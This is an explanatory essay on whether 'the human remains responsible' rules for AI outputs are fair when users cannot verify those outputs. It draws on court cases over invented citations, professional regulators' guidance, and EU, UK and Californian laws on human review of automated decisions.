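# Whether "the human remains responsible" rules hold when users cannot evaluate AI outputs

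## What the rule says, and what it means to be unable to check an output

When a person acts on a wrong output from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, someone may have to explain the error or pay for it. Professional regulators, legislatures and AI companies often put that burden on the person who used the output. A *user-responsibility rule* is any rule, guideline or contract term that does this. Such rules cover lawyers and doctors who use AI at work, as well as members of the public who ask a chatbot about a rash or a tenancy. They are easiest to defend when the user can tell a good output from a bad one, which is much harder for some outputs than for others.

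An invented case citation is among the easiest AI outputs to check. The High Court of Justice, in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), dealt with actual or suspected use of AI by English lawyers. In one document, a barrister had relied on a 2020 decision about temporary housing for homeless people that does not exist. Its reference number belongs to a dispute over a charity's business rates, as anyone can find out in about a minute by typing the number into the National Archives database of judgments. In the same document, the barrister also misstated the Housing Act, writing that a council must do something the Act says it *may* do. That error takes longer to catch, because the reader has to open the Act and know that the difference matters.

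Doctors cannot check some computed risk scores. In May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) authorised Clairity's Allix5, software that reads a screening mammogram and returns the percentage probability of breast cancer within five years. According to the Breast Cancer Research Foundation's *A Breakthrough in Breast Cancer Prevention*, the software picks up patterns in the tissue even where the mammogram looks normal to the human eye. AuntMinnie's *NCCN updates breast cancer screening guidelines*, a trade-press report, describes American guidelines for 2026 that count a woman as at increased risk from 1.7% upwards and link that finding to extra imaging. A doctor who sees a score of 1.8% cannot work out whether it should have been 1.5%. Waiting five years would not settle it either, since most women with either score will not develop breast cancer in that time.

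The *developer* is the company that builds the model or system, here Clairity. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts it to use, such as the Boston hospital that gave the first score in clinical practice, as reported in AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC*. The *user* is the individual who reads or acts on the output. When the user is a professional, a bad output mostly hurts someone else, such as a patient or client. When a member of the public asks a chatbot for advice, a bad output usually hurts the user, and the developer and deployer are often the same company.

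### Three forms of the rule

The oldest form of the rule is a professional duty. The High Court of Justice held that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work, and that the duty also binds a lawyer who relies on a colleague's AI research. It saw no difference from relying on a trainee's work. The court also quoted guidance for judges, which describes AI tools as a poor way to find new information "you cannot verify independently". Read with that guidance, the duty requires lawyers to check the results they use and leave out any they cannot check. Lawyers lose little by leaving those results out, because they can still do legal research in the older ways. The loss is greater in a field where unaided work is worse than the machine's.

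Legislatures have written human review into statute. Under the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the maker intends the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation and not to rely primarily on it. This condition doesn't require the doctor to review anything, but it makes the patient's safety depend on the doctor's review. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as failing the condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients or their carers. It also excludes software that analyses medical images, which is why Allix5 needed authorisation.

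The rule also appears in contracts. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern the consumer version of ChatGPT outside Europe, tell users that they "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case". Users accept that they rely on outputs at their "sole risk", and the company caps its total liability, so far as the law allows, at the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous twelve months. The minimum age is 13, with a parent's permission required below 18, so a thirteen-year-old has the same duty to evaluate outputs as a pharmacist. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make the corporate customer "solely responsible" for evaluating outputs, which moves the burden to the deployer.

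Unlike a lawyer's duty to check, a consumer's duty comes without training, a licence or a regulator who can take the licence away. Nobody enforces it, and in practice it gives the company a defence if the user later complains.

### Answerability, liability and blame

"Responsible" can mean at least three things in these texts. *Answerability* is the duty to explain and justify a decision, for example to a regulator or a client. *Liability* is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. *Moral blame* is the judgement that a person acted badly, given what they knew and what they could have done. A person can bear any one without the others.

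The solicitor in the *Ayinde* case had to answer for false material even though, according to Edge (2025), a barrister who appeared in the case, the court had no reason to suspect him of submitting it deliberately. The court referred him to his regulator over how he had responded once the other side raised the problem and how he had checked the competence of the barrister on his own side. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a similar decision by a federal magistrate judge in Delaware. The judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over authorities that AI had invented, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute and still took responsibility for it.

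Liability without blame is ordinary in law. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a statement on how English law applies to harms from AI. The statement does not bind courts, but they are likely to consult it. It covers non-delegable duties, which a party still owes after handing the task to someone or something else. A hospital's duty to treat its patients safely is one example. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a hospital is likely to be liable if an AI system causes the harm the hospital had to guard against, even if the hospital was not careless in allowing the system's use. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, notes that an employer can similarly be liable for an employee's wrongful use of AI without being personally at fault.

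A person can be to blame without being liable. A doctor who accepts a score without opening the patient's history has behaved badly even if the score is right and the patient is unharmed, but there is nothing to compensate. Courts also respond differently depending on state of mind. The High Court of Justice explained that a lawyer in England commits contempt only if they know the material is false or have no honest belief that it is true. If the lawyer was only negligent, the court can still order them to pay the costs their conduct caused.

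The "sole risk" clause in a chatbot's terms fits none of the three. A user who bears their own loss goes uncompensated, but doesn't owe anyone an explanation or money.

Being unable to check an output weakens some kinds of responsibility more than others. It is a strong reason not to blame someone, but a weaker reason to excuse them from answering for their decision. A doctor who could not recompute a score can still explain why she used the tool and what she did to find out whether it suited her patient. Where liability does not depend on fault, being unable to check may not reduce it at all.

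### How evaluation fails

The rule needs users to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Researchers who study people working with AI call this "appropriate reliance", and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experimental papers on it. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. On this definition, a user who follows a very accurate system every time gets good results but is merely complying with it, not relying on it appropriately.

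One psychological obstacle is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny or to miss what it fails to flag. The FDA divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where users follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where users fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. It says the bias grows when a situation calls for urgent action. Experimenters have measured automation bias in trained professionals. It concerns checks that people could make but don't, whereas in the failures described below, even a diligent user may be unable to check the output.

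**The user lacks the knowledge.** People often ask a question because they do not know the answer, so they have little to check the reply against. The judges' guidance implies something similar when it recommends AI for reminding lawyers of material they "would recognise as correct". A tenant who asks a chatbot about eviction law would recognise very little of the reply as correct. She can look for a second source, but she would need to know some law to tell whether it applied to her.

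**Checking takes as long as doing the work.** An output's *verification cost* is the time, skill and information needed to find out whether it is right. Checking the invented citation takes very little work compared with doing the research. Checking a summary of a thousand documents takes much more, because the only sure way to learn what the summary left out is to read the documents. If a review takes ten hours by hand and checking the tool's version takes one, the tool saves nine hours. If checking takes ten hours, the tool saves nothing, and a user who still reports saving time has not checked properly. Some of the software that the FDA exempts comes close to this. One of the FDA's examples ranks chemotherapy drugs for a doctor and supplies the full reports of the underlying studies, and the FDA expects the doctor to have the time and training to assess them.

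**The information is hidden, or comes too late.** According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the taskforce's draft statement defined AI partly by its opaque reasoning and the user's limited control over its output. The breast cancer score is also opaque, and its accuracy can be checked only years later and across a group. If a thousand women each receive a score of 2%, about twenty should develop cancer within five years, and only somebody who follows all thousand can find out whether they do. The FDA therefore requires Clairity to test the software on data that it did not use for training, compare predicted with observed risk across the whole range of scores, report results for subgroups, and keep monitoring performance after sale. The company must also give users a summary of the tests and a list of the software's limits. A doctor can use these to check whether her patient resembles the women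 on whom the company tested the software, but not whether her patient's own score is wrong.

**The system is better at the task than the user.** Suppose that on yes-or-no questions a system is right 90 times in 100 and a doctor 80 times, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in 26 of the 100 cases, and the system will be right in 18 of those. If the doctor overrules the system every time they disagree, she scores 80, as she would alone. If she always defers, she scores 90, but her review adds nothing. She can score higher, up to 98, only by telling the 8 cases where she is right from the 18 where she is wrong, and she has no way to do that in this example. More documentation or more time may not help her much. Avoiding the tool is not always safe either. According to Whittaker, the taskforce thinks a professional could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent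 colleague would have used it.

**Illness, age or distress impairs the user's judgement.** A healthy adult might see at once that an answer is bad when someone who is feverish, twelve or suicidal would not. Impairment is also more likely with some questions than others, since people ask about illness when they are ill.

### Negligence, defective products and the injured person's own carelessness

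Where no contract settles who pays, most claims for accidental harm are for *negligence*. A claimant has to establish all four of its steps. Suppose a risk score is falsely low, so a woman gets no extra imaging, and two years later her doctors find a cancer that the imaging would have shown.

The defendant must first owe the claimant a *duty* of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps not to harm people their conduct foreseeably affects. A doctor plainly owes one to her patient. The second element is *breach*, where the ability to check matters most. A professional must show the skill and care of a competent member of the profession, but does not have to be right. If no competent doctor could have seen that the score was wrong, failing to see it is not a breach, but using the software on a kind of patient for whom it was never validated might be. For *causation*, a court normally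 asks whether the harm would have happened without the breach, though it can relax that test where several parties each contributed to a single injury. Finally, there must be *damage*, a harm of a kind for which the law gives compensation.

The same steps apply to developers. According to Whittaker's summary, the taskforce thinks a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others did not test enough. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* points out that if nobody was careless, the loss typically stays with the injured person.

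*Strict product liability* is the main exception. It makes the maker of a defective product liable for death, injury or damage to private property without proof of carelessness. The claimant still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but the case against the maker does not depend on how well anyone checked the output. The exception is currently narrow in the United Kingdom. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers goods, and Whittaker explains that software is unlikely to count unless it is part of a physical product. The Act therefore covers a household robot but probably not a chatbot, although the Law Commission, which reviews English law, plans to reconsider this.

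*Contributory negligence* reduces an injured person's damages to reflect their own carelessness. A claimant with a loss of £100,000 whom the court holds one-quarter to blame receives £75,000. The taskforce's example, which Mishcon de Reya repeats, is a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it leads through serious hazards which another route would avoid. If the driver did not know this, the argument for a reduction is weaker, because a person who could not have recognised the danger was not careless in missing it.

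## The case for keeping professionals responsible

Professional regulators do not dispute that AI outputs can be hard to check, but they still hold the professional responsible. Most of their guidance covers what a professional or firm must do before relying on a tool. The law firm Beale & Co, reviewing recent guidance, sees professional bodies moving towards "a shared position" in which AI may assist the work but the professional stays responsible for its use. That position leaves a lot undecided, including how many of the outputs anyone has to look at.

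### What the regulators require

The Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies (CCAB), an umbrella group for five British and Irish bodies, gives the plainest version of the rule in its *Draft statement to the accountancy profession* (2026). The statement reminds accountants that they "cannot abdicate responsibility" for what their AI tools produce. It says they should never take an output at face value and should verify it against authoritative sources. If they hand a task to an AI agent, meaning software that works through several steps with little human intervention, they remain professionally responsible for the outcome.

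The CCAB wrote the draft in the same way. Several AI tools produced versions, the CCAB's ethics group refined a composite of them, and specialists at the member bodies then reviewed the text. The CCAB accepts entire responsibility for the draft's conclusions but disclaims liability to anyone who relies on the document. The text is not final. The CCAB (2026) invited comments and scheduled a discussion of them for 25 September 2026.

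*Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out the binding standard that the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has applied to its members worldwide since 9 March 2026. It covers AI outputs with a material effect on a service, such as a recommendation about which part of a building to investigate for a fault. The surveyor must decide in writing whether the output is reliable enough for its purpose, stating the assumptions made, each concern about reliability and whether anything could reduce it. A qualified, named surveyor must prepare or supervise that decision and accept responsibility for using the output. If the output isn't reliable enough, the surveyor must tell the client in writing and give reasons.

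When a firm produces outputs in bulk, RICS requires it to examine random samples at regular intervals rather than every output. The firm remains accountable for all of them, including those nobody checked. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 valuations and 20 are wrong. A random sample of 50 will contain one of the wrong valuations on average. The firm gets a rough idea of how often the tool errs, but the other 19 wrong valuations go out to clients, and the firm is accountable for them.

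The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, has moved furthest from checking outputs one at a time. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is aimed at the central technical teams that build tools for audit firms. The FRC describes four ways for a firm to gain "appropriate confidence" in a tool's output:

- designing the system to suit its intended use
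- certifying it, which includes testing it on that use
- training staff and setting rules for them
- having a competent person review the output or oversee the system.

A firm can do less testing, training or review if it does more of another. Consistently good test results and well-trained staff may justify a lighter review. If auditors write their own prompts, central testing is less informative and the review may have to be heavier.

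Two of the FRC's worked examples differ in how much a human reads. In one, a tool summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings, and the auditor must still read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. In the other, a tool reads a company's contracts and scores each for the risk that the company has recorded revenue wrongly. The auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold, but nobody checks each contract to see whether the tool sorted it correctly. The auditor considers whether the overall result fits what she knows of the company, watches for signs of a systematic fault, and decides any cases that the tool refers to her. Otherwise the firm relies on how well the tool did in testing.

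Auditors without AI often test only a sample of contracts too, so this is less of a retreat than it may seem. The FRC considers the audit as a whole, so a firm may tolerate more faulty outputs from a tool if the audit is still less likely to miss a serious misstatement than it would be with the alternative procedures. But Mark Babington, the FRC's executive director of regulatory standards, said in its *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) that firms and "Responsible Individuals", the people who sign audit reports, are still accountable for audit quality.

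Sir Colin Birss, the judge who led recent work on AI in the English civil courts, is stricter about summaries. In remarks reported in TheNigeriaLawyer's *UK Civil Justice Council establishes AI working group*, he accepted that lawyers can use AI to summarise documents, but only if they have read the documents first. He called skipping the reading "crazy".

The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most US states have adapted, gives lawyers more discretion. Under its Formal Opinion 512 (2024), how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a small set of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not have to read every contract in a larger set. According to Vaquill AI's *ABA Formal Opinion 512 generative AI lawyers guide*, the lawyer remains fully responsible whatever level of review she chooses.

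The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, adopted guidance in 2024 under which a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. She should have a rationale for following a recommendation and should document her reasons if she departs from it. If the AI gives a score she cannot recompute, her rationale for following it has to be her reason for trusting the software.

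The regulators also want firms to document their use of AI. RICS requires firms to keep a register of the AI systems they use and a separate register of risks, which they must review at least every quarter. Firms must train the staff involved at least once a year, and individual surveyors need a basic understanding of how AI systems fail. They must tell clients in writing, in advance, when they will use AI and for what. In the FRC's contract example, the auditor records on the audit file why the tool suited the engagement, which contracts it selected and what risk indicators they showed. If the tool missed something, an investigator can then see why the firm trusted it, even if no reviewer could have caught the mistake.

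### How courts have applied the rule to lawyers

Courts have mostly seen the problem in its easiest form, the invented citation. Such citations became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York case in which Roberto Mata sued an airline over a knee injury from a serving cart. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and several of the cases it returned did not exist. The lawyer tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and he accepted the answer that it was. After the airline's lawyers reported that they could not find the decisions, Mata's lawyers filed purported extracts from them.

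The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. According to Vaquill AI's summary of the ruling, he objected to their filing AI output unchecked and then standing by it. The summary also quotes his remark that there is "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool for assistance". The lawyers would have been in a much better position if they had admitted the mistake when the other side raised it.

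In June 2025, two senior judges in England's High Court decided two cases together in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). In the first, the housing dispute described earlier, the barrister cited five invented cases. She denied using AI to draft the document. Chambers' *What does Ayinde tell us about the use of AI* quotes the judges' view that she had given no "coherent explanation for what happened". The solicitor who instructed her said his office did not usually check what barristers produced.

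The judges thought the barrister's conduct serious enough to justify contempt proceedings but did not start any, partly because she was very junior and had already faced public criticism and a referral to her regulator. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. A paralegal who had worked on the case under the solicitor's supervision received no sanction.

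The bank case, *Al-Haroun*, shows more clearly that clients pay lawyers for reliable research. A man was suing Qatar National Bank for many millions of pounds, and his solicitor filed material citing 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. The client had done the research himself with AI tools, and he apologised and accepted responsibility for the errors. The judges still did not excuse the solicitor. They thought it extraordinary for a lawyer to depend on his client for accurate legal research, and referred him to his regulator too.

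Whittaker, in *Professional conduct and AI*, argues that commentators should focus less on the technology in *Ayinde* and more on the people who used it. That seems right, and it limits how widely the decision applies. A lawyer who cites a case vouches for it, and she can easily confirm that it exists. The decision is good authority for requiring professionals to make checks that easy, but much weaker authority for holding an auditor responsible when her tool wrongly marks one contract in several thousand as safe.

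The judges also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures against the misuse of AI, and warned that courts would ask in future cases whether they had done so.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, has since considered whether lawyers need new rules for AI in court documents. A working group under Birss consulted on proposals in the Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), published in February, and issued its final report in October. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), the group concluded that regulation should start with lawyers and their professional regulators. It did not recommend that lawyers declare AI use in written arguments, provided the document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it.

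Witnesses are different because a court wants their evidence in their own words. The group recommended that witnesses of fact declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. Experts would have to disclose any such use of AI in enough detail for the other side to test their evidence. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the group made 15 recommendations and rejected a general requirement for lawyers to identify the tools they used.

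The report is final, but it doesn't change the rules of court by itself. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to draft a practice direction, which tells parties how to follow those rules. The group also wants urgent work on guidance for people who represent themselves. These people fell outside its remit and have no professional regulator to guide or discipline them.

### The argument for the rule

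Regulators rarely argue for the rule at length, perhaps because their members already accept it for everything else they sign. The first argument for it is that clients rely on the professional, not on the tool. An audited company's shareholders never see the software, have not agreed to its terms and mostly could not judge its output. They would find a risk score even harder to assess than the auditor does. In *Al-Haroun*, the solicitor relied on the client instead, which understandably surprised the judges.

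The professional also chose to use the tool and benefits from it. RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors professional judgement* cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy BCG in which a large share of regular AI users saved a working day or more each week. It would be odd for a surveyor to keep the saved time, charge for a professional opinion and leave the client with the errors. RICS also says that surveyors have to use their judgement to frame the work at the start and take responsibility for the result at the end, which an AI system cannot do for them.

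Regulators can also retrain, suspend or strike off professionals, which gives them a reason to be careful throughout their careers. Software has no licence to lose, and a surveyors' or lawyers' regulator usually has no power over the company that developed it, though a court may be able to make that company pay damages.

Keeping a professional responsible also helps with the problem of many hands. A single audit finding might depend on a model from one company, a search component from another, prompts by the audit firm's specialists and a decision by the auditor. After a failure, each contributor can plausibly blame another. RICS partly avoids this by having a named surveyor accept responsibility before anyone relies on the output, so the client knows whom to ask. This is a strong reason for making someone answerable, though being named does not by itself show that the person was at fault.

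Nobody has to use an output they cannot check. This is the reply to the obvious complaint that it is unfair to hold people responsible for errors they could not have detected. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel cannot steer, but we still blame her if she set off knowing she was exhausted, because she could have stayed at home. In the same way, a professional who could not have spotted an error could still have declined to use the output. If that is true, the rule can be fair even for outputs that are impossible to verify.

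### "Then do not use it"

Declining to use AI works well where an older method still works, as in legal research. The CCAB requires accountants to decline or stop work when safeguards cannot reduce a threat to the profession's ethical principles to an acceptable level. RICS requires firms to compare AI with the available alternatives, and to record why AI is the most appropriate tool, before using it for anything material.

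A professional can decline only if she realises that she is relying on AI and cannot check it. The lawyer in *Mata* thought he had checked, and told the court he had not known that ChatGPT could make cases up. That excuse has become less credible since 2023, but a lawyer may now rely on generative AI without having decided to. Kher points out in the *New Law Journal* that developers have built it into many publicly available search tools.

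The argument weakens further when an employer chooses the tool. In both of the FRC's examples, the firm selects the model, requires auditors to use prompts that specialists have written and tested, and decides how much review they must carry out. This is reasonable, since specialists tend to write better prompts and can test them in advance. But one of the FRC's reasons for tighter central control is that reviewers may not reliably spot faulty outputs. The auditor may therefore have the least say over a tool when its output is hardest to check, which is when the argument depends on her freedom to decline.

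The CCAB recognises that accountants may come under pressure to meet a deadline by using AI outputs whose sources and accuracy they have not checked. It says they have a duty to challenge inappropriate use and escalate their concerns, but neither the CCAB nor RICS gives employees a right to refuse a tool, or any protection if their employer penalises them for refusing. RICS does require firms to tell clients how they can opt out of AI "if at all", so clients may not have that choice either. A partner can decline a tool fairly easily, but a second-year trainee who declines one that everyone else on the engagement is using may lose their job.

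It would be fairer to assign responsibility to whoever made the choice. The FRC does some of this by holding firms accountable alongside the individuals who sign, and so did the judges in *Ayinde* when they addressed heads of chambers and managing partners. The firm would answer for selecting and testing the tool. The individual auditor would answer for what she controls, such as whether she used it on a suitable engagement, dealt properly with the cases it referred to her and reported anything odd. She would not be to blame if the tool misread a contract that the firm's method never gave her to review.

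Declining to use AI is sometimes the wrong decision. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks that failing to use AI could be negligent, and the ABA considers it conceivable that lawyers will eventually need AI to do certain tasks competently. If the doctor in the earlier example refuses to use the more accurate system because she cannot check it, ten more patients in every hundred get a wrong answer. The FRC applies the same reasoning when it tolerates some faulty outputs for the sake of a better audit.

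A defender of the rule can accept this and say that the doctor should use the system and take responsibility for the decision to use it. She would then answer for whether there was good evidence that it works on patients like hers, but not for failing to see that a particular result was wrong. This seems to me the most defensible version of the rule, and RICS and the FRC have already adopted much of it for outputs that firms produce in bulk.

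It does require evidence about the tool, which can be hard to get. The FRC acknowledges that audit firms usually cannot obtain the data on which a language model was trained, and may not be able to examine how a bought-in component works. It does not rule out such tools, but suggests the gaps may affect how much testing a firm should do. A large audit firm can test a tool on contracts from many industries, but a surveyor working alone probably can't do anything comparable. Under the standard by Pullinger and Rowlands, she must write to the supplier to ask about the accuracy of its training data, any known risk of bias and the extent of its liability. If the supplier tells her little or nothing, she has to record the missing information as a risk. She may still use the tool if she judges its output reliable on the evidence she has, and she is accountable if that output is wrong.

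## Laws that put a human reviewer in charge

Unlike professional regulators, legislatures can bind AI suppliers, banks, insurers and employers. Some of their laws on human responsibility for AI require a human to review a system's output, or at least to be able to overrule it. Others reserve a decision for a particular kind of person, such as a licensed doctor. California has also barred defendants in cases about harm from AI from blaming the AI. Few of these laws include anything that would show whether the reviewer can tell a wrong output from a right one.

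### Requiring a review

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight. They cover "high-risk" systems. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), these include some used in hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine.

Article 14 binds the developer, which the Act calls the "provider". Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must build the system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The developer must also supply it in a way that enables the people in charge of oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

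- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely.

The stated purpose of human review is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements. The reviewer is therefore meant to catch errors that the developer's precautions missed, which are likely to be among the hardest to spot.

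The Act is unusual among statutes in naming a psychological bias, automation bias, but it only requires that people be helped to stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether awareness is enough and argue that the Act gives too little weight to design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A recruiter who knows all about automation bias may still accept nearly every ranking if she has only ninety seconds for each applicant.

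The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. However, if legislators consider this requirement disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, all areas where a false match can do great harm.

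The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority matters because a trainee who spots an error but cannot overrule the system cannot protect anyone. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months in most cases, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk.

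These two articles come closer than most laws to requiring a reviewer who can evaluate the output. They do not set a maximum caseload, a minimum time per decision or a share of errors the reviewer must catch, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The IAPP trade article *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* criticises firms for treating an organisational chart as proof of oversight.

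*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. If an inspector slipped 20 known errors into 1,000 rankings of job applicants and the reviewer caught only four, the firm could still pass a checklist because it had appointed and trained someone. Regulators have a good argument for running the experiment because Article 14 includes the word "effectively".

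The EU AI Act's high-risk duties cannot be enforced yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The delay covers the whole group of high-risk duties, including Article 26 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

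Legislators explained in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Omnibus kept the oversight duties as written but weakened a more general duty about training. Developers and deployers of any AI system previously had to *ensure* that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, because legislators thought the stricter duty was too heavy for smaller firms.

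These rules do little to help someone who asks a chatbot about a rash. The Act does not count people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers, so they have no duty to oversee it. A general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so its developer does not have to make it possible for users to oversee it.

### "Solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

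The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a human, even if that person contributes nothing. European data protection authorities anticipated this. Under their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, a "token gesture" does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the gap further in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how the agency had scored her, it described its method only in general terms, treating the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated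 decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's argument, the woman would have had nobody to ask, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender would not have known how the agency calculated the score.

This test is better than checking only whether a human is involved, because it depends on how much the score determines the decision. But it does not establish whether the human can evaluate the score. Two loan officers may both draw strongly on the score, following it every time. One may do so because she has no idea how to question it. The other may have a much better reason, because she has compared years of scores with actual repayments and found them more accurate than her own judgement.

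In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not define "meaningful" more fully, but ministers can make regulations about it.

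The same Act makes automation easier. For most significant automated decisions, organisations no longer need to rely on one of the GDPR's exceptions, although stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. There is a fairly strong case that "meaningful" involvement requires the ability to reach a different conclusion, since a reviewer without that ability hardly contributes to the decision. It is unclear whether courts will read the Act that way.

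### Naming who decides

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they will pay for it. California's Senate Bill 1120 governs their use of AI in these decisions and, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, took effect on 1 January 2025. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may determine medical necessity. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

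The reviewer must be competent in medicine, not in software. This is a sensible way to deal with opaque software, because a clinician who reads the file and reaches her own view doesn't need to know how the software produced its result. But checking a proposed denial this way takes about as long as deciding the case without AI, which may be why insurers objected. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024) records that three insurers' associations opposed the bill unless legislators removed the clause giving clinicians the final say.

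Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued in the California Senate's *Assembly Committee Unanimously Approves the Physicians Make Decisions Act* that an algorithm does not fully know a patient's history and needs. The Assembly committee's analysis illustrates this point well. Researchers trained models on data from 15,000 pneumonia patients to find those at greatest risk, and one of the most accurate models recommended treating people with asthma as outpatients. Asthmatics in the data had died less often than other patients, but only because hospitals automatically gave them more care. A doctor who saw "asthma" in the file would know that the patient needed that care. The example supports human review when the reviewer knows something the software has missed, which will not be true of every error.

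Even before SB 1120, California allowed only licensed professionals to issue denials, but a doctor's signature does not show that she read the file. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the news organisation ProPublica reported that over two months, doctors at the American insurer had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process.

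SB 1120 would not allow a denial on medical necessity after a 1.2-second review, since nobody can consider a patient's history in that time. But to enforce the law, a regulator would need to know how long the clinicians took and how often they disagreed with the software. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) tells insurers to review each tool's performance periodically and to make the tools available for inspection. It repeats the requirement for a competent clinician but sets no minimum review time and no test of whether clinicians catch the tool's errors.

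California law does more to make the reviewer answerable. When an insurer writes to a treating doctor to refuse care, the letter must give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the decision, so the doctor can call and ask why.

Colorado has followed with a slightly weaker law. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139*, approved in June 2026 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, bars insurers from denying care "solely on the output" of an AI system. A competent clinician must review and approve the denial, and insurers must disclose their reviewers' qualifications to the state. California requires the clinician to make the determination herself, while Colorado lets her approve one the software has drafted, which is easier to do without much thought. The legislators also wanted clinicians to be "accountable for these decisions", so they plainly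 intended clinicians to do more than sign.

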